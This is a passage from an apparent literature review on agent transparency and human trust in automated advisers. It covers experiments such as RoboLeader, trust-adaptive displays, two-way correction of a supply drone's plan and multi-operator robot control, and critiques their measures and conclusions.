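| One group for each score | 2 bits | 0 |
| Every zone separate | 3 bits | 0 |
| East and west, each with scores 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 1 bit | 9.25 |

The amount of information on a display is a poor guide to its value. Separating low from high danger removes nearly all of the error with one bit of information, while dividing the map into east and west is just as complex but does not help.

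Sanneman and colleagues measured prediction error, which they call distortion, instead of informativeness, because some mistakes matter more than others. In the example, going from one group to two adds one bit of informativeness, as does going from two to four, but the first step removes far more error.

The experimenters then tested whether distortion and complexity correspond to people's understanding and workload. In one task, participants had to learn which squares in a five-by-five grid an agent valued. They saw a coloured map that simplified the grid into one to eight regions. They ranked the grid's features by importance, drew the best route across it and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. Some maps grouped squares by position instead of value, which let the experimenters vary distortion without changing complexity.

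The results from 45 people largely supported the method. In both grids tested, greater distortion went with poorer rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97) and poorer routes (−0.68 and −0.63). More complex maps went with higher workload in one grid (0.53), but the correlation in the other was not statistically significant (0.23). The correlation across both grids combined was significant. In a second task, which used colours instead of locations, distortion again predicted how well people ranked the features but not how well they planned a route. The experimenters attribute this to the more complicated graphics.

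These experiments tested the two measures but did not compare a display chosen by the method with one made by a good designer. Participants had no time limit and no other work to do. The method also requires the designer to specify Y in advance. A map that compresses an agent's danger scores efficiently could leave out the detail that would show the operator a score is wrong.

### Changing the display during the task

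The right amount of information may also change as the operator becomes busier or more trusting. Wang's second study included a display that adjusted its detail to the participant's current trust. With this display, trust grew about as quickly and to about the same level as with the most detailed fixed display, although it did not always show all the detail.

Akash and colleagues adjusted the display according to estimates of trust and workload. Their participants searched 15 simulated buildings in each mission. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury if they met gunmen. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot's recommendation was right 70% of the time. The low-transparency display gave the robot's finding and recommendation, the medium one added a bar showing how much danger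 the robot had sensed, and the high one added the thermal images.

In their model, trust and workload are hidden states that can each be high or low. The controller estimates trust from whether the person agrees with the robot, and workload from how long they take. After each decision it updates the probability of each state, allowing for the display, the type of recommendation and whether the robot's previous advice was right. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people recruited online, who had used each display for one mission. The controller then picks the display with the best expected reward over the coming decisions, where

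reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds. The decision reward counts time spent searching and recovering from injury, and the response-time reward counts time spent deciding. A second of searching or recovering counts the same as a second of deciding when the weight ζ is 0.5, about ten times as much when it is 0.91, and nineteen times as much when it is 0.95. At 0.5, the controller never showed the thermal images and usually chose the medium display. At the higher settings, it showed the images when the person was very likely to be in the high-trust state, to discourage the person from following the robot blindly.

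Akash and colleagues tested these three settings in two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people. Always showing the images still produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The controllers' results fell between those of the low and high displays on both measures, and moved closer to the high display's as ζ increased. With ζ at 0.91, for example, people made better but slower decisions than with the medium display.

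The controller lets a designer balance speed against accuracy, but its estimates of the person's state are questionable. In the fitted model, a person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and a person in the low-trust state disagrees more than 99% of the time. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than agreement, and the controller can't distinguish someone who studies the images and agrees because the robot is right from someone who agrees without thinking.

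A related weakness is that the reward calculation assumes a person's chance of agreeing depends on their trust but not on whether the advice is right. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance of gunmen, so a person loses an average of 9 seconds by following the advice and 7 by wearing heavy armour. When it recommends heavy armour, they lose 7 seconds by following the advice and 17 by ignoring it. In this model, a person does best by always wearing heavy armour, losing 7 seconds per building. Someone who could read the images perfectly would lose an average of only 5 seconds, by wearing light armour only in safe buildings. The calculation leaves out this ability to tell good advice from bad, which is the main reason to show the images.

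Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated trust and workload as independent, and that they fitted the model to missions in which the display never changed, although the controller sometimes changed it rapidly. They did not compare the controller with a display that varied at random but showed the images as often as the controller did. If that display produced equally good and fast decisions, estimating the operator's trust and workload would have brought no benefit.

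## Trust: telling good advice from bad, and agreeing too readily

A trust questionnaire, like Akash and colleagues' controller, cannot distinguish a person who has studied a robot's images from one who agrees without thinking, because both may say they trust the robot. Higher trust is therefore not a success in itself. It can lead operators to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, but also bad advice they would otherwise have caught.

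Transparency can raise trust in two ways. An operator who checks the agent's reasons can learn where it does well and where it fails, and adjust their trust to the situation. An operator who does not check them may still take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence, and so trust every recommendation more, including the wrong ones.

The hypothetical operator in the earlier example initially accepted 60 of 75 right recommendations and 10 of 25 wrong ones. Either route could lead them to accept 68 of the right ones.

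| | At the start | Agrees more readily | Checks the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.07 | 2.16 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.24 |

The operator who simply agrees more readily makes three more correct decisions, because the agent is usually right. A rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that transparency improved anyone's judgement. If the agent had been right only half the time, the same increase in agreement would have lowered correct decisions from 70 to about 65. Either better judgement or readier agreement could also explain why people performed better after Pharmer and colleagues told them which features a collision-avoidance aid used.

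Trust in an unreliable agent can also rise for a good reason. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that operators may trust such an agent more once it shows when it is very uncertain, because they can then rely on it to warn them. A questionnaire that measures only how much they trust the agent would not reveal that reason.

### RoboLeader: a reason helps, but a time stamp undoes the benefit

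RoboLeader is an agent that relays a supervisor's goals to a team of robots, so the supervisor doesn't have to direct each robot separately. In an earlier study, people became complacent when RoboLeader was highly autonomous. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory to test whether showing people the agent's reasons would prevent this complacency.

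Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. An icon on the map marked each possible hazard on the planned route, such as a bomb or dense fog, and RoboLeader suggested a detour as the convoy approached. Messages from a commander revealed whether the hazard was real or had cleared. If it had cleared, the participant was supposed to reject the detour.

Each person completed three missions of about half an hour. Each mission included six suggestions, two of them wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation. Some of the commander's messages were meant for other units, and a busy participant could easily miss the one message that made a detour unnecessary.

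The experimenters divided 60 people, mostly students, into three groups of 20. RoboLeader gave the first group only its suggestion. It gave the second group a reason as well, such as a potential bomb on the route. The third group also saw how long ago RoboLeader had received the report behind its suggestion, for example one, four or six hours. The table gives the average for each group.

| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
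|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right advice rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

When the agent gave no reason for its suggestions, participants accepted more than half of the wrong ones, although the map and the commander's messages gave them enough information to reject them. Six of the 20 accepted every wrong suggestion. Wright and colleagues point out that this contradicts an earlier claim that operators will not accept recommendations unless they know the reasons for them.

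Participants who saw a reason accepted only about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. They were better at telling good suggestions from bad, with sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, rising from about 1.4 to 2.2. They also leaned less towards agreeing, with response bias (c) moving from −0.8 to −0.2. This is probably because they could tell from the reason what to check. Someone who reads "potential bomb" can look for the commander's latest message about a bomb, instead of having to work out from the proposed detour alone which message matters.

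Adding the time of the report removed most of this benefit. Participants accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, and sensitivity fell back to about 1.7. The experimenters had added the time to encourage participants to assess the quality of the information. They concluded that participants had instead deferred to RoboLeader because they could not tell whether the report was out of date.

Overload does not explain the result well, because participants who saw the time reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and their overall workload was no higher. They also answered questions about their surroundings more accurately. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants gave less attention to the route and more to everything else.

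People may also have found the report more persuasive because the time stamp made it look well documented. Replacing the time with a meaningless serial number would test this. If people still accepted more wrong advice, the report's appearance of authority would explain the result better than ambiguity about its age.

Trust was highest in the group that saw the time stamp and lowest in the group that saw only the reason, which made the best decisions. A designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would therefore have chosen to include the time stamp. Wright and colleagues interpret the lower trust as a sign that people who saw only the reason were more critical of RoboLeader's suggestions, which was appropriate for an agent that was wrong one time in three.

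The evidence for this reversal is limited. The difference in trust was statistically significant between the two groups that saw reasons, but not between the groups with and without a reason, or in the overall comparison of all three. The published combined scores for trust and usability also do not equal the sum of the separate scores, although they follow a similar pattern. The finding about wrong advice is stronger, because the group that saw only the reason accepted significantly less of it than either of the other groups.

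Response time was a poor guide to complacency. Wright and colleagues expected complacent people to decide quickly, but the participants who saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances and made them fastest, in about 6 seconds compared with 8 in the other groups. Some of these participants may have glanced at the reason and agreed, but such cases were a minority of the group's decisions.

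### When operators can see both routes

In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, the map showed possible hazards on both routes. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, listing each hazard and the weight it had given it. Another 60 people took part, again in three groups.

This time, the reasons made no significant difference to wrong acceptances, which averaged 1.0 without reasons, 0.9 with reasons and 1.5 with reasons and times. The groups averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, and their trust scores did not differ significantly either.

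Participants who saw no reasons already rejected five of the six wrong suggestions, so reasons could not reduce wrong acceptances much further. They also rejected nearly four of the 12 right suggestions, so reasons could have helped them accept more good advice. But participants who saw the reasons rejected just as many right ones.

Comparing the groups without reasons in the two experiments suggests what the extra hazards on the map did.

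| Measure | Hazards shown on one route | Hazards shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Right advice rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 3.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| d′, from the averages | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| c, from the averages | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Sensitivity hardly differs, but people no longer lean towards agreeing. Those who could see hazards on the detour had a reason to distrust every suggestion, good or bad. Wright and colleagues conclude that telling operators more about their surroundings may offset some harmful effects of an agent's reasons. Judging by the averages, the information seems to have made people more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is rough because it involves different people and weighing two routes is harder than checking one.

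The experimenters also used a questionnaire about attitudes to automation to measure participants' tendency to complacency, and divided them into high and low scorers. In the second experiment, low scorers rejected more wrong advice overall. The two groups did about equally well when RoboLeader gave no reasons, but low scorers did better when it gave reasons, whether or not it also gave the time. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes that the reasons seemed to hurt complacency-prone people more than they helped anyone.

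That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The direct test found no significant difference in how reasons affected high and low scorers. The pattern comes from comparing high and low scorers separately within each group, and the group that saw reasons without times had only five low scorers. Complacency scores also had no significant effect on the rejection of wrong advice in the first experiment.

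The questionnaire also probably did not identify people who agree too readily. In the second experiment, high scorers rejected more of RoboLeader's right suggestions and accepted more of its wrong ones, and they rated it as less trustworthy and usable. They seem to have been worse at judging its suggestions in general. Participants with less working memory also accepted more wrong suggestions, which makes sense because they had to remember the commander's messages while watching for threats. If ability matters more than attitude, a shorter message would probably help these operators more than a warning about complacency.

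### Trust from reliability and trust from reasons

Operators also come to trust an agent because it is usually right. Hussein and others (2020) used a simulated swarm of drones to compare this kind of trust with trust that comes from transparency. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. Trust built mainly on reliability led participants to rely more on the swarm and reject fewer of its recommendations. Trust built on transparency led them to reject more of the wrong recommendations, and they performed better.

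The two kinds of trust may differ because an operator can learn from an agent's good record how often it is right, but not when it is wrong. A reason can help with the particular decision if the operator reads it.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same swarm experiment. The swarm was either 70% or 90% reliable, and participants accepted more advice without checking it when reliability was higher. Transparency improved their accuracy by a similar amount at both reliability levels.

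Gegoff and colleagues found a less consistent benefit in the vehicle-assignment task. They gave 193 people a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Every participant saw bars with the Recommender's final scores, and half also saw which conditions affected the scores and how much each added or subtracted. After each of the 120 missions, participants learned whether the Recommender had been right, so they had many chances to learn how reliable it was.

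To score a hit, participants had to accept the right vehicle and correctly say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The choice of vehicle alone would not show whether they had judged the information correctly, because a person can choose the right vehicle while believing a faulty calculation.

With the plainer display, users of the less reliable Recommender rejected more good advice (disuse) than users of the more reliable one. The fuller display's added transparency removed this difference, but users of the more reliable Recommender still accepted more wrong advice (misuse).

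The first of these findings is harder to interpret because someone who accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information did not score a hit, even though they had not rejected any good advice. The evidence on misuse is also limited, because the 90% reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and in some of those it still recommended the right vehicle.

Even so, the finding about misuse matters more for real systems, which need to be highly reliable before anyone uses them. The errors of the 90% reliable Recommender were as visible as those of the 65% reliable one and took no longer to check. But users of the more reliable one had learned that checking was rarely worthwhile, as the earlier calculation of reading time per error illustrates.

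### Higher stakes and reminders to check

If operators stop checking because they expect little benefit, raising the stakes should make them check more. Loft and colleagues tested this in their calculator experiment, where a payment scheme made some vehicle assignments riskier than others.

When a decision was riskier, participants checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, but their workload was also higher. The more transparent display, by contrast, reduced checking without improving accuracy.

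Experimenters have also tried telling people directly to check. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants did the vehicle task with a sparse and a fuller display. Some also received feedback on their trust, with an instruction to take their time and check the display carefully if that trust was inappropriate. The fuller display improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability, but the feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with the fuller display.

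A general reminder of this kind is limited because it does not tell participants what to look for. Someone who has not noticed that a rain symbol is missing may look at the bars again and still not notice. The Recommender's confidence labels were similarly limited, because people spent longer on doubtful advice but did not get better at judging it.

A warning can be more effective when it implies a clear response. Eloy and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunze and others in which a simulated heartbeat showed drivers how certain an automated car was. Drivers with this display took over significantly faster before a collision than those without it. A driver can respond to the car's uncertainty by taking the wheel, without diagnosing what is wrong, but an operator who learns that the Recommender is only 60% confident still has to find out whether this recommendation is bad.

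### Does transparency merely persuade?

The strongest evidence that explanations persuade people comes from research on AI advice outside the control room. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further.

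Some results from the vehicle task fit this account. For example, Bhaskara and others found in 2021 that people rejected wrong advice less often when the display was more transparent. Participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* were more inclined to agree with advice when they had the fuller display, but they did not accept more wrong advice.

But persuasion cannot explain the results of the first RoboLeader experiment. Participants who saw the agent's reasons accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as those who saw none, and their trust scores were, if anything, lower. If reasons simply made an agent more convincing, they should have accepted more. Mercado and colleagues' participants also rejected more wrong advice when they could see the agent's reasons.

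Defenders of transparency can reply that its effect depends on whether the agent's errors are visible and easy to check. The experiments differ greatly in this respect.

| What people saw | What they could compare it with | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLeader's reason, with hazards shown on one route | The commander's latest message about that hazard | Much less |
| The same reason with the time of the report | The same message, but no guide to how old was too old | Nearly as much as without a reason |
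| The Recommender's charts | Symbols on the map, one at a time | No clear change |
| Explanations of an AI's answer to a question | Mainly their own answer | More |

The pattern only weakly supports the reply, because anyone who sorts experiments after seeing their results can find an explanation that fits. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including how often the agent was wrong and how busy the participants were.

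Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The experimenters varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money participants could earn, and all three affected over-reliance. Explanations could reduce it when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. This result qualifies Bansal and colleagues' finding by suggesting that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes too much effort, not only because explanations impress them.

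This kind of check is unusually easy in a maze, because anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Operators can rarely test an agent's reasons so conclusively. They may not be able to tell that a drone's forecast of the wind beyond a ridge is wrong until the drone gets there, and a convoy commander may have no newer report than the agent has. If RoboLeader and the participant had both relied on the same outdated report of a bomb, the participant would have seen nothing on the screen that contradicted RoboLeader's reason.

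This problem also affects explanations that an agent produces from its own calculations. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill described a way to generate a robot's explanations automatically from the model it uses to make decisions. They tested it in an online task where the robot scouted buildings for a human teammate. Some explanations gave the robot's confidence and others its sensor readings. Adding explanations improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions, their trust and the team's performance.

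Such explanations describe the calculation the robot actually made. An explanation written separately could give a good reason for a decision the robot made for a bad reason. But they also repeat any mistake in the robot's model, as the Recommender's charts repeated its mistakes about the rain. They help an operator find the mistake only if the operator knows something the robot does not.

The reply is also incomplete, because people still accepted visible errors from Gegoff and colleagues' highly reliable Recommender. Even when errors are visible, operators need a reason to check for them. Loft and colleagues' payments gave operators a reason, but an operator at work may not know in advance which decisions are risky.

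Designers have more control over what information the operator can check each reason against. "Potential bomb, reported by patrol at 09:10" refers to a message that someone can look up, and a later message from the same patrol would show whether the detour is still necessary. An operator given only "Route safety 0.82" cannot use it to discover that the patrol has since found the road clear.

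## Showing the operator what the agent believes about them, and letting them correct it

An operator who knows that a road is clear can reject a detour around it. But if they can only accept or reject plans, the agent keeps its false report of a hazard and may plan the next route around it too. In the earlier example, the supply drone's operator knows that the airspace west of the ridge reopened at noon and can see from the display that the drone's plan assumes it is still closed, but the display is one-way, so they can't tell the drone.

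The agent can also be wrong about the operator. Suppose the drone circles because its software has recorded that the operator is asking the clinic about the wind. If the operator is busy with another drone instead, nobody is asking, and the drone drains its battery waiting for an answer. A display of the drone's position, reasons and forecasts would not expose this mistake unless it also showed what the software had recorded about the operator.

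### Shared mental models and the two-way SAT model

Psychologists who study human teams explain smooth coordination partly by shared mental models. Team members with such a model understand their surroundings, their equipment, each other and their usual ways of working together in compatible ways, so they can predict what the others will do. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, explains that their knowledge must lead them to expect the same things but does not have to be identical. For example, the operator and the drone's software must have matching information about who is checking the wind, but the operator need not know how the drone calculates air resistance.

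*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* uses this idea to extend the SAT model. In the extended version, the agent still shows its goals, reasons and forecasts, and also shows its understanding of the operator's tasks and the tasks they share. The operator tells the agent their own goals, reasons and expectations.

The extended model is also dynamic. When the drone chooses the eastern route, that choice determines which constraints matter and what arrival time it forecasts. If the drone then falls behind that forecast, it plans again. Wind and terrain affect this cycle only through the drone's data, but the operator has what the paper calls a privileged loop into it. The operator can change the plan, question the reasoning or supply information about the likely outcome at any time.

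The paper argues that operators need to know the agent's plan and the reasons for it in order to intervene well, and that the agent can find the best plan only if it knows what the operator wants. It also suggests that two-way communication could prevent information overload, because operators could tell the agent what information they need. But operators would have to spend time composing messages and answering questions, so the exchange could just as easily add to their work.

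A shared model can also stop working when the situation gets busier. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie imagine a software navigator that directs a human driver to a series of waypoints. With a few waypoints, it can give each one's exact position and order. With many, they propose giving only the next waypoint and a map of where the others are densest. The driver would have less to take in, but could no longer spot a mistake in the planned order. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

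### What a robot should convey about its operator

Lyons had already described part of this in 2013 as robot-of-human transparency, in which a robot conveys its awareness of the person it works with. He divided it into a teamwork model and a human state model.

Under the teamwork model, the robot should convey which tasks it is responsible for, which belong to the person, and how much autonomy it currently has. Lyons suggests dividing the work by stage: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The supply drone might do everything except choose the route. A display of this division would show the operator that the drone was waiting for a decision.

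The human state model covers the person's mental, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might offer to do more of the work. One that detects fatigue might alert the person, or take control if their condition made the situation unsafe. Lyons cites cars that monitor their drivers as early examples.

Operators can correct some of these beliefs more reliably than others. They know whether they are calling the clinic, so the agent should normally accept their answer. They may misjudge how tired they are, though, because fatigue can impair judgement. An agent that always accepted "I'm fine" would do little to protect a tired operator, but one that never accepted it could take control from an alert operator because of a faulty sensor. Designers therefore have to decide for each kind of belief whether the operator's correction is final.

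The Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply robot, displayed what its software inferred the soldiers were doing. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* calls this a first step towards two-way transparency. But every version of the display that the experimenters compared included this information, so the results cannot show whether it helped. Participants also had no way to correct the robot's inferences.

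### One correction, step by step

At 14:18 the supply drone proposes flying round the east end of the ridge and begins to circle. Its first message must give the plan, the assumptions behind it and what the drone will do if nobody replies. Listing every assumption would make the important ones hard to find, so the software could replan with each assumption changed in turn and show only those that affect the route. The airspace closure would appear, but the air temperature probably would not. This method cannot reveal assumptions that the designers never represented in the software.

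The drone also has to show what its software infers about the operator, in this case that they are calling the clinic about the wind. The message should include the evidence for this inference, such as a call that began at 14:16, and what depends on the inference, such as the drone circling until 14:23. The inference may be out of date. For example, the call may have ended at 14:17 without the software registering it, and the operator can see this error only if the display shows the evidence.

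The operator then corrects the assumption about the airspace. They have to identify the assumption, give the new information and say how far it applies, for example "western airspace open since 12:00, for all flights today". A vaguer message, such as "ignore the western restriction", might lead the software to also drop a height limit near power lines. Choosing the closure from a list would avoid this ambiguity, but a list covers only changes that its designers anticipated.

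The operator can also be wrong, although accounts of two-way transparency tend to emphasise the operator correcting the agent. For example, the authorities may have closed the airspace again at 14:10 and the drone may have received the notice. The drone should then show the operator the newer notice before it replans. An agent that accepts every correction without comment does not protect operators from their own mistakes.

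Finally, the drone confirms the change. The confirmation should state exactly what has changed, the new plan and its expected results, because "Understood" would look the same whether the software had removed one restriction or two. By 14:20, the drone has used another 2% of its battery and has 80% left. If the western route is 25 km, it will arrive at 14:45 with 55%. Flying home the same way takes 43%, so it can return, which the eastern route would not have allowed. If the software reused the battery reading from 14:18, it would wrongly predict arrival at 14:43 with 57%. The drone should also tell the operator that it no longer needs the wind report, so that they can end the call.

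The agreement can still break down later. If the wind drops and the drone returns to the valley without sending a message, the operator will look for it in the wrong place. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out that such surprises become more likely as people give robots goals and leave them to work out how to achieve them. The drone should therefore report any departure from the confirmed plan, even when the new plan is better.

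Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, argue that the SAT model does not explain how to highlight changes or help people and agents negotiate over them. They propose Goal Terrain, a shared display of the team's goals that would flag where events differ from the plan and suggest ways to repair it. For example, if a team searching a road for one suspicious package found several, the display would show how this affects an approaching convoy and suggest options such as slowing the convoy. They present Goal Terrain as a concept and leave testing it to future work.

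### Seeing, predicting and directing

In 2014, Johnson and others set out observability, predictability and directability as requirements for people and robots that depend on each other. The review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* treats transparency as observability and predictability. Directability is separate, because a display can make an agent easy to observe and predict without letting anyone change what it does.

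For the drone, observability means the operator can see its route and the assumptions behind it. Predictability means they can tell where it will be in five minutes and what it will do if they don't reply. Directability means they can change an assumption, goal or route without flying the drone by hand. The requirements also apply in the other direction, so the drone needs some information about the operator's tasks and intentions, and a way to ask for a decision.

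Letting operators direct or correct an agent can make it less predictable. If two operators can both direct the drone, each will find it harder to predict. An agent that learns from every correction may also behave differently on the next flight, so its operator needs to know whether a correction applies once or permanently.

### Adjustable priorities in the IMPACT planner

IMPACT, a planner funded by the US Department of Defense, met several of these requirements. It helps one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The operator chooses a "play", a template for a mission such as scouting a route, and sets priorities such as speed or sensor type. The software then generates plans and shows how well each one matches those priorities. The operator can revise the constraints and ask for more detail on the reasons for a plan.

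Setting priorities first may also help operators spot a poor recommendation, because it gives them something to compare the recommendation with. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a flight-planning experiment in which 36% of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves went on to choose it. The experiment did not test whether setting priorities first would lower that figure.

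*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two ways to direct such a planner. The agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot is running late and the task has become more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the agent replan, or suggest using an aircraft and let the agent work out the consequences.

To illustrate the first method, suppose the ground robot scores 4 out of 10 for timeliness and 9 for picture quality, while the aircraft scores 9 and 5. The agent chooses the vehicle with the higher weighted average.

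| Weight on timeliness | Weight on picture quality | Ground robot | Aircraft | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 7.5 | 6.2 | Ground robot |
| 40% | 60% | 7.0 | 6.6 | Ground robot |
| 60% | 40% | 6.0 | 7.4 | Aircraft |

The recommendation changes only when the weight on timeliness passes about 44%. An operator who raises it from 30% to 40% sees the same recommendation and may conclude that the agent ignored the change. Showing the new scores would show that the agent registered the change and that the decision is now close.

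Suggesting the aircraft is quicker than changing the weight, and is certain to change the plan unless the agent finds an obstacle. But the agent does not learn why the operator prefers the aircraft, so it may choose the ground robot again next time. Changing the weight conveys the reason, but it may also alter other plans the operator was happy with. A planner therefore needs both methods, and should show which plans a new weight would affect.

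In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, students chose between plans from a simpler simulated agent but could not revise its constraints, so the promising results do not show that these controls work. Barnes and colleagues describe a later simulation in which serving military experts used IMPACT in realistic missions. They present it as a demonstration of the whole system, which is weaker evidence for the adjustable constraints than a comparison of IMPACT with and without them would be.

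### An architecture for communication

Barnes and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory also describe the software an agent needs for this kind of exchange. They warn that a human team is only a metaphor for a person working with an agent. An agent may represent the world as rules, probabilities or quantities to optimise, while a person also uses imagery, emotion and rules of thumb. A correction that is clear to the operator must therefore pass through several stages before it can change the agent's plan.

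An interface receives the operator's speech, text, drawing or gesture. A language component determines what the input means in context. A cognitive component, which contains the agent's model of the world and its reasoning methods, uses this meaning to update the plan. Some of these methods are hard for people to follow, so an interpretation layer translates the results into terms the operator can understand.

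This structure helps locate failures. The drone may have misinterpreted the message about the airspace, or interpreted it correctly but failed to update its map. It may also have replanned correctly but explained the new route badly. A confirmation that only repeats the operator's words can at most rule out the first failure. To show that the correction has changed the plan, the software has to generate the confirmation from the updated plan.

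Understanding language takes more than recognising words. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put a glass of water down, which has to work out that it should look for a table rather than drop the glass or leave it on the floor. One solution they discuss is Controlled English, which uses a specialised vocabulary and knowledge of a particular field. Software of this kind worked with a person on intelligence analysis in a laboratory, but they caution that it may fail in new situations. They were writing in 2019, before agents built on language models made freer conversation practical.

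The agent also needs a way to form beliefs about the operator. Barnes and colleagues describe PsychSim, a program in which simulated agents model other agents and use those models to decide how to act. Its developers first applied it to a school with a teacher, students and a bully. One of them later helped build it into a robot that explained its recommendations during a reconnaissance mission. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that agents still struggle to anticipate what a person needs to know, so an agent should show the operator what it believes about them instead of silently acting on those beliefs.

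### Testing a robot that asks questions

Researchers have tested parts of this theory. Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues (2019) observed in *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* that it was still unclear what form communication should take to make a human-robot team effective. Lakhmani's dissertation examines two aspects of that communication: whether the robot shows its prediction of the person's reasoning, and whether it asks the person questions.

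Participants played a soldier watching the outside of a building while a simulated robot searched it. They clicked buttons to report people and vehicles and whether they were dangerous. One display covered only the robot's decision-making, while the other also showed its prediction of the participant's decision-making. With each display, the robot either just provided information or also asked questions. Lakhmani recruited 49 people and analysed data from 40, each of whom experienced all four combinations. He had calculated that he needed at least 36 to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller ones.

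Participants found the robot more lifelike, likeable and intelligent when it asked questions, but they also missed more targets. Answering its questions reduced the number of targets they identified correctly only when the display showed just the robot's own decision-making. Lakhmani had predicted that this combination would cause the most errors. Seeing the robot's prediction of their reasoning may have helped participants understand why it was asking, or prepared them for the question.

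As with RoboLeader's time stamp, people gave better ratings to the version they performed worse with. Lakhmani had also expected the questions to improve situation awareness and trust, but the main findings he reports are about participants' accuracy and their impressions of the robot.

Lakhmani wanted to study a continuous exchange in which each side builds on the other's messages, but this was not feasible with his robot, so his experiment used individual questions instead. He also did not compare a robot whose plan participants could correct with one whose plan they could only observe. The drawback he found therefore applies to answering questions. An operator who volunteers a correction at a convenient moment might be less distracted and end up with a better plan.

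### Two operators and nine robots

When several people direct the same robots, each operator also needs to know what the others are doing. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) studied this with real robots and 18 university students working in pairs. Each pair used tablets to direct nine robots, which had to move six objects to a goal area within eight minutes. Large objects were worth two points and small objects were worth one, for a maximum of eight.

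If both operators commanded the same robot or object, the system followed the latest command, so one person could accidentally cancel the other's instruction. Some of the displays helped prevent this by showing the other operator's commands. Two of them also let operators mark an object they planned to move, which put a red symbol on their teammate's screen. The system then did not have to infer this intention from the operator's behaviour.

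Each pair played four games, one with each display, in random order. The first display gave no feedback. The second put labels on the robots in the camera view that showed information including their current task and direction. The third put status panels and a log of the other operator's last three actions at the edges of the screen, and the fourth combined the second and third.

| Measure | Result across the four displays |
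|---|---|
| Understanding of the teammate's intentions | Highest with the combined display, lowest with no feedback |
| Understanding of the robots | Highest with labels on the robots, lowest with no feedback |
| Overall trust | Highest with information at the edges |
| Effort | Lowest with the combined display, highest with no feedback |
| Mental demand | No significant difference |
| Points scored | No significant difference |

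The combined display was best for understanding the teammate, but it ranked third for understanding the robots, even though it included all the robots' labels. The extra information may have drawn attention away from the labels, but the statistical test compared all four displays at once, so it does not show which individual displays differed.

Participants also rated their own understanding, but Patel and colleagues did not check whether participants were right about their teammates' intentions. Like SART ratings, these ratings could therefore reflect confidence as much as knowledge. A stronger test would have been to ask each person what their teammate would move next and compare the answer with what happened.

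With only nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on points. Scores also tended to improve as the pairs gained experience, and Patel and colleagues, who acknowledge the small sample, suggest that this learning hid any benefit of the displays. Random ordering prevents learning from consistently favouring one display, but learning still adds variation that makes a small effect hard to detect.

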